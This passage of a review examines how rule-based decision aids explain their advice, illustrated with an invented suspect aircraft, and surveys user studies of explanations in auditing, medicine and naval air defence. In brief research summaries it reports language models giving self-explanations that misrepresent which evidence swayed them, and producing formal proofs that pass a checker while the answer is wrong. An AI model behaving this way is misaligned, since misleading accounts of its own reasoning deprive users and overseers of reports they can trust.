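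Answer set programming is a family of logic languages for rules of this kind. An answer set is a set of conclusions that passes the following test:

1. Guess a set of conclusions. For Track 17, the guess is that it is suspect and closing, that the ship should warn it, and that it is not on a diversion.
2. Delete every rule with a "not known" condition that the guess contradicts. There are none here.
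3. Strike the "not known" conditions out of the remaining rules.
4. Apply these rules to the facts. If they yield exactly the guess, it is an answer set.

Some programs have several answer sets. In an example that Eiter and colleagues adapt from the Bremen Town Musicians, the owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the owner sells it. Each outcome gives one answer set. If the user asks why the owner sold the donkey, the explanation is that it was not a musician, which is supported only by the assumption that the owner sold it. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) labels such points as assumptions and does not explain them. A decision aid with rules like these could recommend either of two actions, and a faithful explanation would have to disclose that the program had picked one.

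*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) explains conclusions with s(CASP), a program that works backward from a question, much as MYCIN did. For every rule, s(CASP) also writes a dual rule, which gives the conditions under which the original fails. If a rule says that a track is on a diversion when either the controllers or the pilot report one, its dual says that the track is not on a diversion when neither has reported one. When a rule joins its conditions with "and", the dual joins their opposites with "or". For example, a track is not suspect if it sends a reply, is on a civil route, or is on a known diversion. s(CASP) can therefore answer a "why not" question with a proof, whereas MYCIN needed separate routines to search its history tree.

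For Track 17, the justification would look like this:

- The track is suspect, because
  - it sends no transponder reply, and
  - it is outside every civil air route, and
  - there is no evidence that it is on a diversion, because
    - there is no evidence that the controllers have reported one, and
    - there is no evidence that the pilot has reported one.

The program's standard wording is "there is no evidence that" for something it failed to establish and "it is not the case that" for an explicit negative fact. This distinction would help with the failed receiver. If the designers treat silence as missing evidence, the operator reads "there is no evidence that the track sends a reply" and may ask whether the receiver works. But the explanation mentions diversions only because someone wrote an exception for them.

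The main test case was a program that advises on chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of medical guidance. When it recommends ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs, the justification includes the stage of the disease, a measurement of heart function, and the lack of evidence of danger, based on no evidence of pregnancy or a past swelling reaction. A physician can check those last two points with the patient. A rival tool, xclingo, left them out because it does not justify negative conclusions. It took 1 minute 53 seconds, compared with about a third of a second for s(CASP), because it worked through 1,024 answer sets that differed in unrelated treatments. Producing the justification slowed s(CASP) by 15 percent at most. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which explains legal decisions with similar tools, reports an average of 1.65 seconds for an explanation graph over 30 test cases. Delays this short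 would not be a problem for an operator who has five minutes.

Arias and colleagues also keep justifications short by printing only one reason when there are two. In an example about eye treatment, the patient's lack of money and the choice of a corrective lens both count against laser surgery, but the program prints only the lack of money.

They write that AI systems are used less because they cannot explain themselves in human terms, and that a list of rejected treatments increases trust because a doctor can check it. They measured computing time, but not doctors' trust or willingness to use the program.

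### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A plain "why" often conceals a comparison, as *Explainable Answer-set Programming* (2023) notes. An operator who asks "Why a warning?" may mean "rather than nothing" or "rather than sending a fighter", and the two questions need different answers. Eiter and colleagues describe a formal method for such questions. Applied to "Why is Track 17 suspect rather than civil?", with the original rules, it works as follows:

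1. Find the smallest change that would make the track civil and not suspect. It would have to send a civil code and be on a civil route.
2. Work out the reasoning that leads to "suspect" on the real facts, and the reasoning that leads to "civil" on the changed ones.
3. Leave out whatever the two have in common.

The answer contrasts Rule 1 and its two facts with Rule 4 and its two conditions, so it mentions the civil route. A record that stops at the first failed condition would leave that route out.

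The smallest change may be to a rule. Eiter and colleagues add a rule to the donkey example that no donkey over 21 can be a musician. The owner then sold this 25-year-old donkey partly because of the age rule, without which it could have been a musician. In a military aid, the obstacle might likewise be a standing order, and the operator would know to call a superior instead of checking the radar again. Designers can also limit which facts may change, so that the answer does not depend on an impossible change.

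Counterfactual explanations answer a related question: what would have to be different for the aid to recommend no warning? With the hostile airfield included, there are four smallest changes:

- The track turns away.
- Its range is 40 nautical miles or more.
- It sends a transponder reply, and the airfield report is false.
- It is on a civil air route, and the airfield report is false.

Each change breaks both minimal explanations. The last two show the combinations of facts that Debrief's test would miss.

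In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define several versions of the question "Why P but not Q?", compute causes for both P and Q, and compare those causes. They also analyse how hard each version is to compute.

### Arguments for and against a conclusion

A proof of the winning conclusion may leave out evidence that pointed the other way. Argument-based methods keep it. An argument is a chain of rules that leads from facts and assumptions to a conclusion, and one argument attacks another by contradicting something in it. Suppose that the aid can build three arguments about Track 17:

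- **A:** It is silent and off the routes, so it is suspect, assuming that it is not on a diversion.
- **B:** Controllers issued a diversion notice for this area, so it is on a diversion.
- **C:** The notice expired an hour ago, so it no longer applies.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands, B falls, and A stands again. An operator who knows that the controllers extended the notice can see at once which argument to reject. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) uses trees of attacking arguments to explain why a conclusion is or is not in an answer set. The US Navy has also tested a display of evidence for and against.

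Such trees can become long, and Arias and colleagues object that this approach may give too much detail. A contrastive question can shorten the answer. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) gives the example of a web shop that a program classifies as fraudulent. The full explanation lists every reason. If the user asks only why one exception does not apply, the answer is that the police know the owner. If the user asks about another exception, the answer is that someone recently withdrew the shop's registration.

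### Explaining probabilities

In these methods an argument either holds or fails, but an operator may also want to know how strong the case is. MYCIN's explanation facility printed certainty factors, but Elsaesser (1987) objected in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* that most expert systems' explanation facilities did not explain how certainty changed when a rule fired. A reader can easily mistake the factor printed with a rule for the certainty of its conclusion.

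His example is a drug test that detects 90 percent of users. Many people conclude that someone who tests positive has a 90 percent chance of being a user. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 use the drug and that the test wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It flags 45 users and 95 non-users, so the chance is 45 in 140, or about 32 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(user | positive) = P(positive | user) × P(user) / P(positive) = 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

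Elsaesser believed that people reason better about probability in words, so his facility translated each step of this calculation into words. It had eleven phrases for probabilities, from "highly improbable" to "almost certain", and ten for changes, from "a great deal less likely" to "a great deal more likely". It chose the phrase for a change by dividing the new probability by the sum of the new and old probabilities. A rise from 0.91 to 0.95 gives 0.51 and a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 gives 0.83, so the facility treats the second rise as much larger, although both are 0.04.

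He tested the explanations on two groups of about 50 technical staff at MITRE, an American research organisation. Both groups answered seven probability problems by choosing one of five ranges, but only one group's problems included an explanation. Most people without explanations ignored the starting probability, while those with explanations shifted noticeably toward the correct range. This is evidence that the explanations improved understanding, but it does not show that people would accept them. He reports that a consultant predicted officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency would "never use" a Bayesian aid, but that the toxicologists he interviewed there seemed to find the explanations acceptable. He called such testimony the weakest kind of test.

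Words can also hide a mistake in the numbers. One of his printed examples starts with "not quite an even chance" (at most 0.45 in his table) that a chemical causes cancer, describes a positive test as "quite likely" (at least 0.73), and ends with "highly probable" (at least 0.82). If "quite likely" is the overall chance of a positive result, as his design implies, Bayes' rule limits the final probability to 0.45/0.73, or about 0.62, which is too low for "highly probable". A program could catch this by checking the phrases against the calculation, but a reader who saw only the words would probably miss it.

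### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic deals with a different problem, the vagueness of words such as "near". A condition can be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center, Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, propose fuzzy if-then rules for an aid that helps operators plan missions for swarms of drones. With invented numbers for Track 17, the four steps of their design are:

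1. **Turn measurements into degrees.** "Near" is fully true at 20 nautical miles and false at 60, so at 30 it is true to degree 0.75. "Fast" is false at 200 knots and fully true at 500, so at 350 it is true to degree 0.5.
2. **Apply the rules.** "If near and fast, urgency is high" holds to the degree of its weaker condition, 0.5. "If not near, urgency is low" holds to degree 0.25.
3. **Combine the results.** High urgency has weight 0.5 and low urgency has weight 0.25.
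4. **Convert them into one figure.** If high urgency scores 9 and low urgency scores 2, the weighted average is (0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 2)/0.75, or about 6.7.

"The track is near and fast, so it is urgent" faithfully summarizes the main rule but leaves out the boundaries of "near", which someone had to choose. The range is known exactly, so the 0.75 is not a probability.

In the German design, a learning program adjusts these boundaries and the weights of the rules but cannot alter the rules' structure. If it moved the outer limit of "near" from 60 miles to 40, the urgency of Track 17 would fall from 6.7 to 5.5, but the sentence would stay the same. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that learning could make the system less intuitive even with the structure fixed. They expect operators to trust it more than an unexplained system, but the paper contains only a plan for testing this.

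### Language models as narrators of a proof

Explanations built from proofs and templates read as stilted English. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write fluently, so researchers have begun to use them to word explanations while a rule engine does the reasoning. In preliminary work that Eiter and colleagues describe, a language model interpreted the user's question, a solver found a minimal set of conflicting rules, and the language model put that set into plain words.

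A language model that narrates a proof can leave something out or add something. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) had language models explain single rules that a program had extracted from large databases of facts, and three people checked each explanation. With a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo left out an average of 0.10 relations per rule and invented 0.22 entities (people, places or things absent from the rule). It averaged 3.94 out of 5 for correctness, and rules with three parts scored lower than rules with two. With a better prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.67. These models are now several generations old, and a single rule is easier to describe than a whole proof, so the figures do not indicate how well a current model would narrate a proof.

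One omitted relation for every ten rules could matter a great deal to an operator, although the researchers call the omissions and inventions negligible. If the model left "outside every civil air route" out of Rule 1, the operator would read that every silent aircraft is suspect. In rare cases, Gemini also added a remark that a rule was probably flawed. Such a remark could be a useful warning, but a designer should label it as the model's comment because it is not part of the proof.

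A program can check the model's wording against a minimal explanation. Suppose the model writes, "The aircraft is silent, fast and closing on the ship from 30 miles." The speed is not in the minimal explanation, so that reason is invented. The sentence also omits a reason that is in the explanation, the aircraft's position away from the air routes. The program can reject the sentence and print the template version. It would have more trouble with "The aircraft is ignoring the ship", which suggests an intention that no fact supports.

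Researchers have tried several such checks:

- *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires every number in a narration to come from the underlying calculation and every cited factor to appear with its observed value. It also compares the recommended action with the one the calculation implies. The narrated system is statistical, but the same checks would suit a rule engine.
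- *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) has a language model translate sentences into logic, and then a fixed algorithm turns the logic back into sentences, so that differences in meaning become visible.
- Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, use a language model to simplify a formal description of who may access a computer system. Their tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the formal one by counting cases, and falls back on the formal version if the match is below a threshold that the user sets.

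The last of these has been tested with users who reviewed changes to access policies, and it raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39 to 93 percent. The study measured decisions rather than trust, and it shows that a checked summary can help people find errors. However, an operator facing an approaching aircraft has less time to read than someone reviewing an access policy at a desk.

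A more cautious approach uses templates to produce the first draft. In *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (2026), fixed patterns turn a logical expression into awkward English, and a language model that is also given the expression then smooths the wording. This leaves the model less to invent, but does not guarantee that it preserves the meaning. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026) builds medical explanations from rule traces and leaves using a language model to word them for future work. The model could use only content that the trace supports, but nobody has yet evaluated how well the system could enforce this.

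A language model's narration of a proof can be checked against the proof, but its explanation of its own recommendation is more generated text, with no record of inference to compare it with. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations by changing details of a question, much as Debrief did with a simulated pilot, and measuring which details altered the answer. On medical questions, they found explanations that misled readers about which evidence had influenced the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such explanations may lead users to overestimate how well they can interpret a model.

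### Language models as writers of rules

Language models can also turn documents into rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a product in which a language model writes rules from legislation or insurance terms, experts test them, and a conventional engine applies them. The paper compares this product with language models that answer directly, using rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of 68 cases on one set of such rules, and it failed all 70 repeated attempts at the other seven. By April, most of those errors had disappeared, with no announced change to the model. An operator could not rely on behaviour that changes without notice, whether for better or worse.

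The engine matched the answer key in all 225 cases because the key consisted of the same formal rules. In a fairer test of 949 cases from an independent legal benchmark, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three language models. Simpson and colleagues work for the company that sells the product.

Errors in the written rules are harder to notice. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) had language models translate reasoning problems into logic and prove the answers. In 20 or 21 of 203 problems from one collection and 4 to 7 of 100 from another, the proof passed the checker but the answer was definite and wrong. In one case, the model translated "a design by Max" as something Max adores. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tried four legal statements and found that three produced code that ran and looked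 plausible but was wrong. Four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but in all three failures, only well-chosen test cases exposed the error.

Military orders contain the kinds of condition that are hard to translate into formal rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) tested such translation on traffic rules, and a rule such as "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban on moving. The model captured many exceptions but did not consistently record which rule had priority in a conflict. If an order is to warn an unidentified aircraft until it answers, and the translated rule omits "until it answers", the decision aid would keep recommending warnings after the pilot had replied. Each recommendation would still come with a valid, minimal and accurately worded proof.

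A proof can also follow correctly from wrong facts. In Malik, Singh and Azad's *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model reads contracts and answers small factual questions, and a rule engine applies company policy to the answers. If the model misreads a clause, the engine's proof still follows from the model's answer, just as the proof about Track 17 follows from the output of a broken receiver. The proof does at least show which answer to check.

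To find wrong rules, someone has to compare their results with what the document's drafters intended. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares formal versions of a law by the decisions they produce. It cites work on European data-protection law in which most failures came from how the law was represented, and fewer from faulty logic. A navy could have two teams encode the same order separately and run both versions on thousands of recorded tracks. An officer could then review the cases where the recommendations differed and decide which version matched the order, but this would miss any misreading both teams shared.

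## Experiments with physicians, auditors and other civilian users

People can be unconvinced by a correct, well-worded explanation or convinced by a faulty one, so researchers have to observe them using a decision aid with and without explanations, or with different kinds of explanation. Most participants in these experiments have been civilians: auditors, clinicians, students and paid online volunteers.

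### Twenty auditors and Toulmin's model of argument

Designers had been building explanation facilities for about two decades when Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, observed how little evidence there was that these facilities affected users' confidence in an expert system. They compared trace explanations, justifications and strategic explanations, and based the comparison on a model of argument from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The invented aircraft Track 17 can illustrate its main parts:

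- The claim is the conclusion: Track 17 is suspect.
- The data are the facts behind the claim: the track sends no transponder reply and is outside every civil air route.
- The warrant is the general statement that leads from the data to the claim. Here it is Rule 1, that a silent track away from the routes is suspect.
- The backing is the reason for believing the warrant: airliners normally reply and keep to the routes.

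Toulmin also allowed for rebuttals, circumstances in which the warrant fails, such as a diversion around a storm. A trace explanation gives the data and the warrant, but only a justification gives the backing. A strategic explanation is not part of the argument for the claim.

In a laboratory experiment, Ye and Johnson asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic audit tasks, and measured how explanations changed the auditors' belief in those conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. A plausible reason is that auditors already know many of the rules and gain little from seeing one printed, but may not have thought about why it applies to the case at hand.

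The result supports the designers who encoded the reasons behind rules, and it supports the moderate claim that explanation helps an aid win acceptance. However, it comes from only twenty people and a simulated system, and Ye and Johnson measured whether the auditors accepted the advice, not whether the advice was sound. They expect the finding to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and cannot readily be checked. Identifying an unknown aircraft is such a decision. The difficulty of checking answers also makes it hard to tell whether an auditor who changed his mind became more accurate or less.

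### Higher trust with worse decisions

Suppose auditors review 100 accounts with an aid that recommends either investigating or passing each one. The aid is right about 70 of them. Because there are only two options, an auditor who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. The numbers and the trust ratings are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 65 |
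| Right advice rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 | 10 |
| All advice accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 75 |
| Average trust rating (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The explanations in this example are purely persuasive, and they reverse half of all rejections whether the advice is right or wrong. They correct five of the ten mistaken rejections but undo ten of the twenty justified ones. Trust and acceptance both rise, but the auditors make five more mistakes. In general, if explanations reverse a fraction *f* of rejections regardless of merit, the number of right decisions changes by *f* × (mistaken rejections − justified rejections). Skilled users mostly reject advice for good reason, so purely persuasive explanations make their decisions worse.

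By the same formula, persuasion is useful when users would otherwise reject good advice. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, cite experiments on production planning and forecasting in which students kept ignoring good advice, even when they could see that the aid was outperforming them and when they were paid for good results. Most of their rejections were presumably mistakes, so almost anything that made them listen would have helped. The experiments also suggest that a good record is not always enough to get an aid's advice accepted.

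An experiment can therefore record one effect of an explanation and miss the one that matters. The systematic review *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework that runs from stimulus to organism, response and consequences. In the audit example, the explanation is the stimulus, trust is a state of the person (the "organism"), acceptance is the response, and the five extra mistakes are the consequences.

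### Who reads explanations, and when

Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, had 260 students match products to manufacturing processes, using a simulated expert system whose explanations varied. He found that facts clarified the advice, traces helped students to duplicate the reasoning, and justifications led them to accept it as sound. As with the auditors, justification had the widest influence on how people saw the system, and Everett concluded that acceptance may depend on justification.

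Justifications even improved ratings of features they did not affect, such as ease of use. Students who liked the explanations apparently thought better of the rest of the system too. A higher score on a trust questionnaire may therefore reflect a good general impression rather than a judgement about the advice.

Everett also varied whether explanations appeared automatically or only on request, and found that having to press a single key could affect whether students looked at one. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed experiments and similarly concluded that people appear not to use explanations that take too much effort to get. They advise designers to make explanations specific to the case and to display them automatically if this isn't intrusive, or otherwise to put them behind a link. They also expect explanations that follow Toulmin's model to bring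 more trust and acceptance, because these justify the knowledge they offer.

Even a convenient explanation may go unread if nothing prompts the user to look. According to Gregor and Benbasat, explanations matter to people when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they lack a particular piece of knowledge needed to solve a problem. In a think-aloud study of a financial-analysis system, users likewise requested explanations when its output looked odd. Explanations on request may therefore fail to expose errors, because wrong advice that looks normal gives users little reason to ask. For example, an operator who expects hostile aircraft may see nothing odd in a warning to an airliner.

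The user's expertise also matters. In a 2006 experiment, 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 more junior, worked through a complex case with a fully functioning system. While the user was entering information, the system gave general explanations, such as how different pieces of evidence relate to each other. It gave further explanations after its recommendation. Many earlier experiments had relied on simulated systems that gave explanations only after a recommendation.

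The junior staff made more use of definitions and of explanations given during data entry, while the senior staff made more use of explanations of procedure and of those given after the recommendation. Users followed the recommendation more often when an explanation facility was available. The experts who read more explanations after the recommendation also followed it more closely, but this may be partly because those already inclined to agree chose to read more.

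Research on groups points to a different effect of expertise. Experts working in their own field were more critical of a knowledge-based system and harder to persuade than novices, who also found the system more useful. Both results can be true, because an expert can be harder to persuade than a novice and still accept more advice after reading the reasons. For a military aid, together they suggest that the newest operators may need the most protection from a persuasive explanation.

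### Length, confidence and format

Gönül and colleagues tested whether the wording of an explanation affects whether people accept a forecast. They gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast of the next value and a range that should contain that value 95 percent of the time. Each forecast came with a justification that was either short or long and either confident or tentative. The students then wrote their own final forecasts, and the researchers treated a small change to the original forecast as acceptance and a large one as rejection.

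The students accepted the ranges more readily when the explanation was long and when it was confident. They all saw the same forecasts, so the difference came from the explanations. Longer explanations can carry more information, which is a fair reason to be persuaded. A confident tone is a good reason only if it matches how often the aid is right. The template writer for Rule 1 could change "is suspect" to "is clearly suspect" and perhaps gain acceptance without adding evidence.

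Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, compared explanations given as a bar chart, a list of rules and a short text. They asked 213 online participants to adjust a simulated egg-cooking machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The settings included the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An optimisation program proposed values, some of which were slightly off, and participants had up to five attempts at each egg. Everyone first cooked three eggs with only the program's proposals, then three more with explanations in one of the three formats. GPT-4 wrote the texts, and the researchers checked them for accuracy.

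Participants produced a perfect egg 54 percent of the time with explanations and 29 percent without. Average trust rose from 58.6 to 61.2 on a 19-item questionnaire scored from 19 to 95, or by about a seventh of a point per item. The gain was 3.5 points with rules, 2.6 with the chart and 1.6 with text, but trust scores did not differ significantly between formats (p = 0.26). With 71 people in each group, this result suggests that any difference in trust between formats is modest, though it does not rule one out.

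The comparison between eggs cooked with and without explanations is weaker than the title implies. The eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. People may also have trusted the system more because they had just succeeded with it. The explanations also contained better advice than the proposals. For an ostrich egg, the program proposed a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the right value was 0.7, but the explanation told participants to try ratios between 0.6 and 0.7. This advice corrected the proposal more than it justified it, and would improve the results by itself.

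Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance, noting that in 44 percent of successes participants had tried values outside the suggested ranges. But every explanation was truthful, so the experiment could not show whether participants would rely on misleading ones.

The three formats in the egg experiment also presented much the same information in different layouts. Trust does differ when the information changes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 literature review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw one of three kinds of explanation for a program's output. One kind was counterfactual, and the other two showed which parts of the input had influenced the result. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The choice between a table and a sentence for Track 17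 may therefore matter less than the choice between a trace and a "what if" answer.

### The explanation effect

Explaining why something might be true tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. In one experiment, auditors considered an unusual change in a client's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods, and were given a possible cause that did not involve an error in the accounts. Auditors who explained in writing how that cause could have produced the change came to believe in it more, while those who wrote an argument against it came to believe in it less.

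The researcher warned that auditors who write explanations of how an innocent cause might work may be more likely to accept a wrong explanation and miss an error in the accounts. Nothing about the client had changed, but thinking about the innocent cause presumably made it easier for the auditors to imagine.

These auditors composed their own explanations, whereas the user of a decision aid reads one produced by a program. Reading takes less effort and may have a weaker effect, so the result does not transfer directly. It does suggest why justifications might persuade users even when the advice is wrong. An operator who reads that airliners normally reply and keep to the routes can easily imagine that Track 17 is not an airliner.

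The result also suggests a remedy. An aid could ask the operator to name one way its recommendation might be wrong, or could print the rebuttal from Toulmin's model beside the backing. Some of the auditors wrote both an explanation and a counterexplanation. The hypothesis was that whichever they wrote first would have more influence, but the data weakly suggested the reverse. If further studies confirm this, the aid should present the reasons for doubt last, just before the operator decides.

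### When the advice is wrong

*Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations by pairing them with advice that was sometimes incorrect. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with the help of an aid. Some explanations gave if-then rules. For example, the aid advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, but would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Other explanations described two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had proved correct.

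Both the rules and the examples seemed to persuade participants to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected this of the examples, but thought the rules were too dry and factual to have much persuasive power. The rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the aid, but neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than no explanation. The researchers suggest that this is because both kinds described a single decision and left out the underlying reason for it. For example, someone who learns that the threshold is 10 degrees can predict what the aid will do on a cold day, but still can't tell whether temperature ought to matter.

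This is one of the closest civilian parallels to a trace from a rule-based aid, although the volunteers had no experience of diabetes, whereas an operator knows something about aircraft. The amount of detail may also matter. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied too much on the system when the explanation listed too many factors from a rule, and too much on themselves when it listed too few.

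Experiments have produced conflicting results about which kind of explanation is safest. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on the fat content of meals, examples helped people recognise the AI's errors. But when other researchers had people classify images and texts, inductive explanations, which go from particular cases to a conclusion, caused over-reliance and were the most persuasive even when the AI was wrong. Designers cannot assume that a type of explanation that helped people spot errors in one task will do so in another.

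Clinicians can follow wrong advice even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

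The experiment bears on the claim that operators will not trust an aid without explanations, although it did not test explanations. After only ten correct suggestions, professionals relied on the system enough to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. The task was simulated, with no patients at risk, and the experiment measured their behavior, not their trust in the product. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts will reject advice unless they know the reasons for it.

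In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with advice from an AI aid. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while incorrect advice lowered it by about 7. If those effects did not depend on how often the aid was right, it would have to be right more than 70 percent of the time to improve accuracy overall, since 3 × 0.7 = 7 × 0.3.

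Advice can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5 percent of the time when the aid was right and 40.0 percent when it was wrong. They were more confident with the aid than without it (1.33 compared with 1.09), but their confidence did not track whether the aid was right. The paper describes the rise in confidence as significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

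Adding explanations to clinical advice has often made little difference. The 2026 imaging review describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of the areas that had influenced it. The prediction significantly improved their accuracy, from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, but adding the map brought no significant improvement, at 88.5 percent. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians written cases of depression, with or without a recommendation and one of several forms of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, which the researchers judged against an expert consensus.

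*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared 117 internal and emergency physicians with 106 radiologists. Explained advice helped the internal and emergency physicians, who were not specialists in the task, when the advice was correct. The radiologists were already accurate on most of the cases and had little room to improve. Each participant reviewed only eight cases, six of which counted in the analysis, and the groups were smaller than planned, so the study could have missed small effects.

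Explanations can also help clinicians tell good advice from bad, so the experiments with bad outcomes do not show that explanations necessarily mislead users. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall than those who saw none at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis also cite a paper titled *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

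One likely difference is whether the user can check the explanation. A clinician can look at a mark that an explanation points to on a scan, but can only decide whether to believe a threshold they have no way to assess. Similarly, an operator can compare Track 17's "outside every civil air route" with a chart but may have no independent way to check "no transponder reply". Checking also takes time. The healthcare review reports over-reliance in some of the studies it covers, particularly when clinicians found the explanations highly reassuring or had to decide under time pressure.

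## Experiments on military tasks

Officers who must decide whether an aircraft is about to attack have only minutes to examine a decision aid's reasons, and people can die if they wrongly fire or wrongly hold fire. The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) after its officers had made both mistakes. The captain of USS *Stark* judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire, and 37 of the crew died. USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. An aid that only made officers quicker or slower to fire would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

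Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why it is hard to judge whether an aircraft is a threat. About twelve kinds of data bear on the judgement, and two or three are seldom enough to settle it. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who slows down at low altitude may be doing so to aim better or for an innocent reason.

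### The TADMUS displays

The TADMUS researchers built a prototype for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together how to respond. An earlier analysis of such officers' work had found that 87 percent of their exchanges about the situation involved matching it to something they had seen before. Another 12 percent involved constructing a story to explain puzzling data. The designers made displays to support both.

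Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish command displays, which tell users what to do, from status displays, which show them the situation that makes an action sensible. An officer who saw only the word "engage" would have to work out the reasons for it before giving the order. The prototype therefore consisted mainly of status displays. One of them, the Response Manager, combined the two approaches by listing the actions in the ship's standing orders, such as issuing a warning, and marking the ranges at which each would be effective and the aircraft's current range.

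The prototype used preset criteria and simple algorithms, so it closely resembled a rule-based aid. It rated each track as a threat or non-threat and ranked tracks by priority, but its designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

The part most like an explanation facility was a display called Basis for Assessment. It listed the evidence for the aid's current rating of a track, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For the invented aircraft Track 17, it might look like this:

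| Rating: threat | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | No transponder reply; outside every civil air route; heading toward the ship; 30 nautical miles away |
| Evidence against | An airliner could fly at this speed |
| Unknown | Altitude; airport of departure |
| Assumptions | The aircraft is armed; its transponder is switched off, not broken; the ship's receiver is working |

A trace explanation of the warning would contain only the first row. The officers can use the assumptions to decide what to check next. If the rating depends on the aircraft being armed, for example, they can send a friendly aircraft to look at it. They would also see that a failed receiver could explain the silence, if the designers had listed that possibility.

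The designers hoped that the lists would counter two habits they had seen in earlier tests: keeping a first impression of a track regardless of new data, and judging a track by information that belonged to something else. Hutchins and colleagues cite some support for this idea from research on Army intelligence analysts, who were less likely to favour confirming evidence when displays made uncertainty about enemy positions explicit.

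### Eight Navy teams with and without the aid

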